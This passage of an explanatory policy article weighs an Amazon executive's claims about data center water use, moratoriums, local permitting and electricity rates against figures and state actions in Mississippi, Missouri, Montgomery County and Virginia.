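Most of Amazon's data centers cool their servers with outside air for most of the year. Kellogg said they use water for cooling at most 2 percent of the year in Indiana and 4 percent in Virginia. These are favorable examples, since Amazon's own figures are up to 7 percent for the Missouri site and 9 percent for Mississippi, two states whose projects he had just praised.

The share of the year in which a data center uses water is also a poor measure of its effect on a community. It doesn't show how many gallons the center uses, and data centers need water on the hottest days, when farms and households are likely to need it too. Amazon has been more specific about two sites. It says the Missouri campus will use less than 0.1 percent of the water that rainfall normally returns to the local aquifer each year, and that its site in Canton, Mississippi, will switch to recycled wastewater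 for cooling in 2027. If those claims are accurate, water is a weaker objection to these two projects than electricity or tax breaks.

Kellogg also cited Amazon's goal of being "water positive," or returning more water to communities than it takes. Amazon aims to meet the goal by 2030. The goal covers water used directly in its data center operations, but not the water power plants use to generate electricity for the data centers.

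### Moratoriums and permitting

Seattle, Amazon's home city, has imposed a moratorium on data centers, which some Amazon employees supported. Three of the company's software engineers testified at city council hearings on data centers, and employees have said they face dismissal for backing limits, according to The Verge. In September 2026, Oregon's governor also called for a moratorium. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, has argued for a federal pause.

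Residents near the proposed sites object for more local reasons. In Montgomery County, hundreds of people filled a high school gym in protest. Many feared that a 900-acre complex would permanently change a farming community, and opponents sued to void the county's approval. Across the region, people have complained about noise, water, energy and secret deals. Spotlight PA (2026) found that developers' gifts to towns do not seem to be changing many minds.

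Kellogg answered that communities already spend years evaluating projects through public meetings, environmental reviews and local hearings. That poorly describes what happened in Mississippi, where lawmakers approved the Amazon package in a special session. Vanderloo said of the normal regulatory process, "We just didn't have the time."

He is right that a moratorium builds nothing, but delay can give officials time to improve the rules before they make a deal that is hard to undo. Mississippi's regulators cannot rewrite Amazon's contract if it turns out to be unfair to other customers. Montgomery County agreed to apply the zoning, road and noise rules in force when it issues the first construction permit, so it can't tighten them for the project later.

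A government can also write those rules without stopping construction. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that moratoriums are no substitute for oversight, and Virginia is a useful test of that view. Amazon opened its first data centers there in 2006. In a 2024 interview with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, Kellogg said the company had invested $63.9 billion in the state from 2011 through 2023 and expected the total to reach about $75.4 billion by the end of 2024. He told Bisnow that Amazon was also moving into more rural counties. He hoped Virginia would stay "data center-friendly."

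Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that unconstrained data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month by 2040 to the electric bill of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, a major utility in the state. The forecast covers the whole industry, but it is hard to reconcile with Kellogg's assurance that the industry's growth is good for everyone on the grid.

In November 2025, almost 20 years after Amazon came to Virginia, the state's regulators responded with a new class of rates for very large customers, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Glaser Schoff and colleagues, a customer must sign up for at least 14 years and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity it reserves and 60 percent of the generation, whether or not it uses them. Kansas adopted similar rules the same month. Such rules address the risk that a data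 center will leave other customers paying for equipment it no longer needs, without a ban.

Kellogg asked Congress for faster permits, a modernized grid and "regulatory certainty." His argument was reasonable. About 70 percent of American transmission lines are more than 25 years old, he said, and new ones wait years for approval. Faster permitting could bring more power onto the grid for everyone. But he did not name a bill or a specific rule to change, and Congress does not control most of the disputed issues in his own examples. State regulators set the retail rates, and Montgomery County's commissioners negotiated the tax break.
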